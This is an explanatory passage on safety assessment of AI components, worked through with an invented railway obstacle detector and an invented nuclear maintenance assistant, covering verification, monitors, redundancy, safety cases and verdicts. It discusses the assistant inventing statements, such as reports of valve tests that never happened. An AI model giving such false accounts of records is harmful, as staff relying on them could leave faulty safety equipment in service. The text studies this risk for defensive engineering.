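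Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One competition benchmark used CNNs trained for provable robustness on small pictures of ten kinds of object. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, one of them classified 83.5% of the pictures correctly and was provably correct and stable on 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same architecture fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. The invented railway detector must find more than 99.9% of obstacles, so a developer could hardly accept such a loss of accuracy.

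Some verification tools gave wrong verdicts. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and 1 from α,β-CROWN. ACT reported proofs of all 200 statements about the image transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may be better at them, but it gave 10 wrong results on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark can't show whether ACT's additional proofs are correct, because its designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. An assessor should ask for the same verdict from two unrelated tools. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

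### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that was specified. Local robustness means that the output stays the same under small changes to the input, whether or not that output is correct. A detector that always reports "clear" is therefore perfectly robust. If a detector misses a crouching person, a tool may well prove that it still misses the person under every small change in brightness.

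The ACAS Xu networks show the same limit. The 2026 competition added 50 statements about monotonic behaviour, meaning roughly that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. The tools found a counterexample to every statement. Those failures may be harmless, but nobody could have predicted them from the 139 proofs.

Properties that matter on a railway are harder to write as formulas than a change in brightness, but some benchmarks come closer to expressing them. One covers every picture that a camera could take while moving slightly, and tools proved 93 of its 100 statements. But the movements were about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a train. Another benchmark uses one network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a given distance and a second to estimate that distance. A proof then covers every picture the generator can produce, but these may not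 include how a real vehicle looks in fog.

Developers could model fog with a formula that blends each pixel with grey, and prove that the detector still finds a particular person up to a blend of 30%. This would be valuable evidence, and much more relevant than robustness to pixel changes of 1/255, but it would apply only to one scene and one mathematical model of fog. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer on the train rounds its numbers, which could change the result when an output is very close to the threshold.

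The invented maintenance assistant still has no precise property to prove, and its language model is far larger than anything in the competition.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If explanations are unreliable and proofs are narrow, developers could avoid opaque networks. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would do the same job as the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

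Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. In her main example, a rule using only age, sex and the number of past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a secret commercial program. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements. Engineers who want to predict pump failures from temperature, pressure and age should try a short list of rules before they consider an LSTM, and an assessor should ask to see the comparison. Rudin's group has also built more interpretable image networks, which compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Users can see which example the network used, but it can remain unclear why the network rated two patches as similar.

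The opposing view is that tested performance can be enough. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and that careful trials justified their use. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021. They considered current explanation methods too unreliable to justify individual medical decisions and recommended thorough validation instead. The MASAI trial of breast screening is a good example of this approach, because it measured the results for patients without requiring anyone to explain the network.

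Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, rejects this reply for large networks. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests shows only that 120 entries are right. People trust a pocket calculator because engineers have a theory of how it multiplies, and the tests support that theory. Worden sees no such theory for a network with billions of weights, so he concludes that nobody can extrapolate from its test results.

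Worden's argument goes too far in two respects. He writes that no deductive method can prove a general property of a neural network across a set of inputs, but the competition tools did this for VGG-16, if only on small sets. His table also leaves out statistics. If tests are a random sample of the cases that will occur in service, 3,000 successes put an upper bound on the overall failure rate, even without a theory. Worden himself accepts a driverless taxi that is safer than human drivers and that nobody can sabotage.

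Statistics can't show what a detector will do with inputs outside the sample, such as a kind of weather that the tests left out. An interpretable model has an advantage here because an engineer can read its rule and see, for example, that it ignores visibility.

The two positions suit different components. There is little reason to accept an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well. For finding people on an open railway line, probably no interpretable model does. Tested performance can then suffice if the required failure rate is measurable and conditions stay within those tested. Such a test can just verify the railway's limit of 1 miss in 1,000. At the strict end of SIL 4, neither testing nor any current explanation would be enough, so the safety argument would have to rest on other parts of the system.

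### A scale of evidence

The following scale ranks claims about a network's reasoning or behaviour by how much they reveal about untested inputs:

| Level | Evidence | What an assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The explanation looks plausible to an expert | Nothing about untested inputs |
| 2 | The explanation changes when the weights or labels are randomised | The method responds to what the network learned |
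| 3 | Changing what the explanation identifies changes the output as expected | The explanation found a real cause for that input |
| 4 | People who see the explanation predict new outputs better, by a measured amount | It generalises to inputs like those in the test |
| 5 | A tool proves a property around particular inputs | The property holds for every input in those small regions, if the tool is right |
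| 6 | A tool proves a property for the whole operating domain | The property holds throughout the domain, if the formula describes it correctly |

A higher level isn't always more useful. A level 5 proof about changes in brightness too small to see may matter less to a railway than a level 4 result about people in fog. Houben and colleagues observe that most safety methods address only one weakness, so an assessor should expect to combine several kinds of evidence.

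Saliency maps for the invented detector start at level 1 and can reach level 3 with the randomisation and covering tests. Local proofs at level 5 may be possible if the network is small enough, but the detector cannot reach level 6 on an open line because no formula describes everything the camera might see. The invented assistant's written reasoning is at level 1 until the plant runs the hint experiment. If removing a cited entry from the record also removes the matching statement from the summary, that statement has level 3 evidence. Of the invented examples, only the small pump alarm with two inputs reaches level 6.

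## Adding safeguards and reaching a verdict: two worked assessments

When nobody can explain a network or prove enough about it, the rest of the system has to keep the network's mistakes from hurting people. ISO/IEC consider it better to use an architecture that tolerates failures than to rely on improving the AI alone. TR 5469 describes three such designs: a conventional backup, a supervisor that limits the network's outputs, and redundant models.

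### Backup, supervision and redundancy

A backup does the network's job, or a cruder version of it, without AI. A monitor checks the network and switches to the backup when it detects a problem. The backup can be as simple as turning off the power. This design needs a safe fallback and a monitor that can detect when it is needed. Braking is a good fallback for a train. But when the hypothetical obstacle detector misses a person, it reports a clear track, just as it does when the track is clear, so the monitor has nothing to react to. Conventional programs that can do the whole job are rarely available, so NCC Group expect most AI systems to hand over to a person instead.

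A supervisor is a conventional program that keeps the network's outputs within a range that engineers have shown to be safe. In a hypothetical cooling system, a network controls a water valve, and any setting from 40% to 100% open keeps the equipment cool enough. The supervisor raises any lower setting to 40% and doesn't need to calculate the best one. If only 68% to 70% were safe, the network could barely adjust the valve. ISO/IEC also warn that fixed limits rarely suit systems that respond slowly. If a tank keeps warming by 4 °C after its heater switches off, a supervisor must switch the heater off before the tank reaches 86 °C to keep it below 90 °C.

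The obstacle detector can only brake or not brake, and neither output is safe in every situation. A supervisor could limit the train's speed instead. A train decelerating at 1 m/s² from a speed of v metres per second needs v²/2 metres to stop, so with 300 metres of visibility it can travel at up to about 88 km/h, ignoring reaction time. At that speed the train can stop in time if the detector recognises an obstacle as soon as it is visible, but the limit doesn't help if the detector fails to recognise a person 100 metres ahead.

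In a redundant design, several models do the same job and a simple program compares or combines their outputs. In their 2022 slides on the draft of TR 5469, Egawa and Mariani reserved this design for cases where neither a backup nor safe limits are known. The published report lets developers choose any of the designs or combine them.

Copies of a network share its faults, so redundancy can protect less than it may seem to. If one computer misses a crouching person, another with the same weights will too. *SafeDSE* (2026), a paper on choosing safety architectures, uses replicated channels against random hardware faults and diverse channels against systematic ones. To make channels diverse, ISO/IEC suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. NCC Group doubt that small variations, such as changing the order of the training data, are enough, because incomplete requirements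 and wrong data would still affect every version.

| Design | Invented obstacle detector | Invented maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | The train can brake, but nothing signals a miss | Staff can read the original record |
| Supervisor | Can match the speed to the visibility, but can't tell whether the track is clear | Ordinary code can block everything except word-for-word quotations |
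| Redundancy | A second sensor that works differently | A second language model as a checker, probably trained on similar text |

Flehmig and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their hydrogen forecasting tool. An input guard checks the sensor signals, a monitor checks the models, and an operator can override the output. Because the emergency shutdown is separate, a fault in the guard or monitor may cause unnecessary action but can't disable the shutdown.

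### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can look for inputs that differ from the training data, since a network's behaviour on those is largely untested. Some monitors compare each input with the training data, and others look for unusual activity inside the network. Developers can also train a second, simpler network to predict when the main one will be wrong.

Checking each value against its normal range can miss unfamiliar combinations of values. Suppose a pump's training data include temperatures from 20 to 90 °C and pressures from 1 to 10 bar, but nothing close to 90 °C at 1 bar. That combination would still pass both range checks. An image has many thousands of values, so far more combinations can be missing from the training data.

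More sophisticated monitors learn from the same training data as the network and can inherit its gaps. NCC Group also report that, with some methods, better detection of unfamiliar inputs means lower accuracy. They conclude that nobody should rely heavily on these monitors at present, and they don't accept a network's confidence value as a probability for reliability calculations. Where possible, they would restrict the operating domain to conditions that a simple instrument can check, or change the surroundings, for example by installing lights.

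Even a fairly good monitor would not be enough for the obstacle detector. Suppose half of the detector's misses involve unfamiliar scenes, and the monitor detects 80% of those in time to stop the train. That prevents 40% of the dangerous failures, which lowers the hazard rate from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of all misses, including those in ordinary-looking scenes.

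False alarms are a problem too. A monitor that checks ten pictures per second and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Requiring several flagged pictures in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the response.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) is more optimistic. It proposes a monitor called FAME as the safety mechanism in a car's safety case, and describes this as a clear path to certification even for the most critical uses. The argument depends on the share of failures that the monitor detects, so an assessor should ask for that share, measured on failures that the developers did not use to build the monitor.

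### A second sensor for the obstacle detector

The present detector is a single channel, so any failure in it disables the whole function. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains that the learned component in such a design needs a stricter target than it would with redundancy or diversity. The railway therefore considers adding a second sensor, such as a radar, that can also apply the brakes. It misses 1% of obstacles as well. A dangerous failure now requires both sensors to miss the same obstacle, and if their misses are independent, the rate is

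1/10,000 per hour × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is ten times better than the limit requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same method for layers of computer security and stresses that the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of notes on driverless vehicles, advises engineers not to assume independence and to use experimental data on correlated failures where possible.

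When two safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Let s be the share of the detector's misses that also defeat the second sensor for a shared reason. The second sensor still misses 1% of the rest by chance, so

hazard rate = 10⁻⁶ × [s + (1 − s) × 0.01]

| Shared misses, s | Hazard rate per hour | Below 10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| 2% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
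| 5% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| 9.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | No, just at the limit |
| 20% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | No |

With s = 5%, the pair is six times worse than the independent calculation gives, but it still meets the limit. It exceeds the limit if s is above about 9%. If the railway allows the sensors only half of the permitted rate, s must stay below about 4%, so 5% is too high.

This can happen even if the sensors share no parts or software, as long as both perform worse in the same conditions. Suppose 20% of obstacles appear in fog, and each sensor misses 5% of those and none in clear air, or 1% overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle in 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of all cases, which gives a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A radar that works well in fog would avoid this problem but might share another weakness, such as missing a person lying between the rails.

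The railway can measure the overlap by collecting obstacles that the detector missed and checking whether the second sensor found them. To meet the limit, the second sensor has to miss fewer than 10% of these. By the zero-failure bound, 29 detector misses would be enough if the second sensor found all 29 obstacles. But if the detector misses 1% of obstacles, collecting 29 misses takes about 2,900 encounters, so the test is hardly shorter than the 3,000 encounters for a single detector.

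If the true value of s is 5%, the pair has only a 17% chance of passing. A plan that tolerates some joint misses could raise that chance to 80%, but it needs about 300 detector misses, or 30,000 encounters. The developer can save time by staging scenes known to be hard for the detector, provided the mix of hard scenes matches real service.

The second sensor also adds its own false alarms. If each sensor causes one false emergency stop per 1,000 hours, the train will make about two.

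### Why meeting the number does not earn SIL 3

A rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour is within the SIL 3 band, but that alone doesn't make the pair a SIL 3 system, because a SIL also requires evidence that the developers have controlled systematic failures, including those that the test conditions didn't trigger. ISO/IEC call for extra attention to such failures in safety functions that contain AI.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes how engineers can treat the network as a component without a SIL or a safety role if an independent safety mechanism meets the full SIL by itself. The railway's second sensor cannot meet the full SIL by itself, because it misses 1 obstacle in 100 and would have to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000.

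Morikawa and Matsubara found no general way to lower the required level just by adding redundant networks, apart from a rule in the car standard ISO 26262. IEC 61508 also has a limited rule. Two sufficiently independent elements can together be rated one level higher in systematic capability, the standard's measure of protection against systematic failure, than each is alone. Under this rule, the network and the second sensor would each need the systematic capability for SIL 2. A conventional second sensor might reach that level, but there is no established method for showing that the trained weights do.

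The independence of redundant networks is also difficult to demonstrate. ISO/IEC would accept an argument based on verification, validation and a simulation that shows no common-cause failures. Because simulated conditions can be too easy, an assessor should give more weight to joint misses recorded on a real track.

### How well people catch a model's mistakes

The main safeguard for the hypothetical maintenance assistant is the person who reads its output. NCC Group consider it realistic, for most nuclear uses, to involve a person in every decision or at least the key ones. They also want operators to be able, in some sense, to do the task themselves, so that they can judge the output.

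Experiments in other fields suggest that people miss many plausible mistakes. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced radiologists both chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

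People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. People checking the output of an assistant that seldom invents anything are in a similar position.

Neither experiment involved maintenance records, and an engineer who compares every sentence with the record should catch many more errors than one who only reads the summary. Still, a plant can't assume a high detection rate.

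The plant can measure how often staff catch false statements by inserting some into the summaries and counting how many the staff report. If they catch 80 of 100, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The plant should insert them sparingly, because staff who know that many summaries are false will read more carefully than usual. At two a week, reaching 100 would take about a year. Someone also has to withdraw each false statement before anyone can act on it.

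### Tracing the assistant's false statements to harm

The assistant writes 200 summaries a week, or 10,400 a year, and 2% of them contain an invented statement. Staff catch 80% of these:

10,400 × 0.02 × 0.20 ≈ 42 uncaught a year

| Share caught | Uncaught inventions a year |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 80% | 42 |
| 50% | 104 |
| 20% | 166 |

The assessor then has to find out what staff would do with each of the 42. Suppose 25 are wrong details that affect no decision, such as a contractor's name. Another 13 report faults that don't exist and lead to unnecessary repairs, which can expose workers to radiation or introduce new faults. The other 4 are falsely reassuring, such as a report of a successful test on a safety valve that nobody tested.

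If 1 in 50 of the untested valves is faulty, and staff rely on the summary alone, the assistant will leave a faulty safety valve in service about 0.08 times a year, or about once every 12 years. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on how often the plant needs the valve and whether another can take over.

The average understates the risk of errors that affect a valve and its backup together. On the redesigned forms, "S" now stands for "suspended". If the assistant reads it as "successful", it may report that both valves passed their tests in the same week. The plant installed two valves so that one fault would not matter, but this misreading would create a common-cause failure between them. The 2% also excludes omissions, which need a separate count.

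Linking each statement to the exact entry behind it in the source records can help, provided ordinary code checks that the entry exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats fabrication as a normal failure to plan for, and recommends grounding the output in sources, checking citations and having someone review the output before anyone relies on it. If links raised the share of inventions caught from 80% to 95%, about 10 a year would still get through, and perhaps one of them would be falsely reassuring. The 95% is an assumption the plant would have to test. A link can also make a false sentence look better supported, especially if the entry exists but doesn't support the sentence and nobody opens it.

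Restricting the assistant to quoting entries word for word would reduce the risk further, although it could still quote the wrong entry or miss a warning. The plant can prevent much of this harm by requiring engineers to read the complete original record, without using the assistant, before they return safety equipment to service. They would lose the time saved on that equipment, but if it accounts for only 30 of the 200 weekly summaries, the assistant would still be useful for the other 170.

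### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, which are statements that can be true or false; evidence, which consists of facts such as test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

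The top claim for the two-sensor system could be: "On this line, in the stated weather and at up to the stated speed, the system has fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour." For the assistant, it could be: "No decision about safety equipment depends on the assistant's output." These claims then need support from more specific ones:

| Subject of the claim | Evidence for the detector | Evidence for the assistant |
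|---|---|---|
| Data | Enough independent scenes for each condition, and an outside audit of the labels | Test records that cover every type of equipment and include missing entries |
| Hallucination | 3,000 hours on empty track without a false stop | A count of unsupported statements in summaries of real records |
| Opacity | Tests showing that detections depend on the obstacle and not the background | Tests showing that a statement disappears when its source entry does |
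| Record of use | Encounters with this version, under the conditions of this line | A trial in which staff also read the full record |
| Safeguards | Joint misses of the two sensors | Audits showing that engineers read the original record |

The opacity tests are the weakest part of both cases because they can't show how either network will respond to an entirely new input. Each case should include this limitation and an explanation of which safeguard covers it.

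The claims also depend on one another, so one labelling fault can undermine three pieces of evidence that look separate. If annotators overlooked people in thick fog, the data claim is false, the measured miss rate is too low, and the test for joint misses leaves out the scenes in which both sensors might fail. An assessor can find such dependencies by assuming each claim in turn is false and checking which others still hold.

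Several companies usually contribute evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds on those of its suppliers. This saves repeated work, but a supplier's case has to cover the conditions in the manufacturer's claim. For example, a camera supplier's case for temperatures above 0 °C can't support a claim about a train in winter.

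Lee and colleagues observe that AI safety cases often compare a system with existing practice because nobody has a reliable set of correct answers. To make this comparison for the assistant, the plant would have to count how often engineers misread records without it. Suppose they wrongly conclude 4 times a year that a valve passed its test. If the assistant adds 4 more such errors, the total doubles. If its errors replace theirs and the total stays at 4, the plant saves time without increasing that risk.

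### The verdicts

| Verdict | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence supports the top claim throughout the intended use |
| Accept with limits | The evidence supports it only for certain versions, places, conditions or tasks |
| Separate from the safety function | The component is useful, but safety can't depend on it, and other measures are sufficient without it |
| Reject | The evidence is insufficient, and no practical limit or separation would make up for it |

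The assessor rejects the hypothetical obstacle detector as a SIL 3 safety function. On its own, the detector fails dangerously at ten times the permitted rate. Adding the second sensor may bring the rate within the limit, but the railway has not yet measured how often both miss the same obstacle, and nobody has shown that the network's weights meet the required systematic capability.

The railway can accept the two-sensor system as an additional safeguard, but only for a specified line, minimum visibility, top speed and exact software version. The driver keeps watching the line, and the existing arrangements have to meet the risk limit without the new system. ISO/IEC's level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure isn't critical to reaching an acceptable level of risk, so the detector moves from A1 to C. It stays provisionally in Class II and still has to meet the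 further requirements for that class. The railway also has to show that false emergency braking doesn't add more risk than the system removes.

This verdict depends on the driver's attention. Suppose the driver used to miss just under 1 obstacle in 1,000 but now relies on the system and misses 1 in 100. Two working sensors may well make up for this, but if fog blinds the radar, only the camera and the driver are left. Each misses 1% of obstacles, and the 9% threshold for shared misses applies to them too. Fog hides obstacles from people as well as cameras, so the share could easily exceed 9%. The railway should monitor how quickly drivers react and withdraw the system if their performance declines.

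The assessor rejects any use of the invented maintenance assistant's summaries in place of the original record when staff make decisions about safety equipment. The component remains Class III at level C, for which ISO/IEC had identified no adequate methods in 2024. Links alone don't change this verdict, because the decision still depends on a reader noticing a false sentence.

The plant can still use the assistant if it keeps the assistant separate from safety decisions. For safety equipment, the assistant only finds and quotes entries, and engineers read the complete record whatever it finds. Staff plan inspections of that equipment from the normal schedule. For other equipment, the assistant may write full summaries with links. This can justify level D only while the separation works in practice. If engineers stop reading the complete record because the quotations are usually right, the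 assistant is back at level C and the assessor's rejection applies.

### Changes that require reassessment

Each verdict applies to one version, one use and one set of conditions. Retraining requires a full retest, and NCC Group add that new errors found in those tests may require repeating the hazard analysis.

| Change | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| Retraining or new weights | All tests of the network, including shared misses |
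| A new camera, radar or computer | The affected channel and its independence from the other |
| A new line, form or type of record | Coverage of the data and the results for the new conditions |
| New instructions or a new search tool for the assistant | Unsupported statements, omissions and links |
| Staff using the output for another decision | The usage level, the route to harm and the verdict |
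| An accident, near miss or drift alarm | The claim that it contradicts, and every claim that depends on it |
| A new edition of a relevant standard | The technology class and the methods behind it |

Updates are a particular problem for the assistant. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may change a language model without notice, so the plant could be using a version that nobody assessed. The contract should fix the version and allow time to test a replacement. If the supplier can't agree to this, the separation has to be strong enough for any output, because nobody at the plant knows what the next version will write.

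The rules for these designs are also still changing. DIN's outline of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 includes requirements for conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI. Once the specification is published, the railway should check its two-sensor design against it, even if the design hasn't changed.

ISO/IEC recommend using incident statistics from operation as continuing evidence. Before the assistant goes into use, the plant should decide which results will trigger a reassessment. At the assumed rates, staff catch about 3 invented statements a week. Nine or more is a reasonable trigger, because that would happen by chance in less than 1% of weeks. A run of weeks with none should also prompt a check, because the assistant may have improved or the staff may have stopped looking. Deliberately inserting false statements and seeing whether staff catch them can show which.
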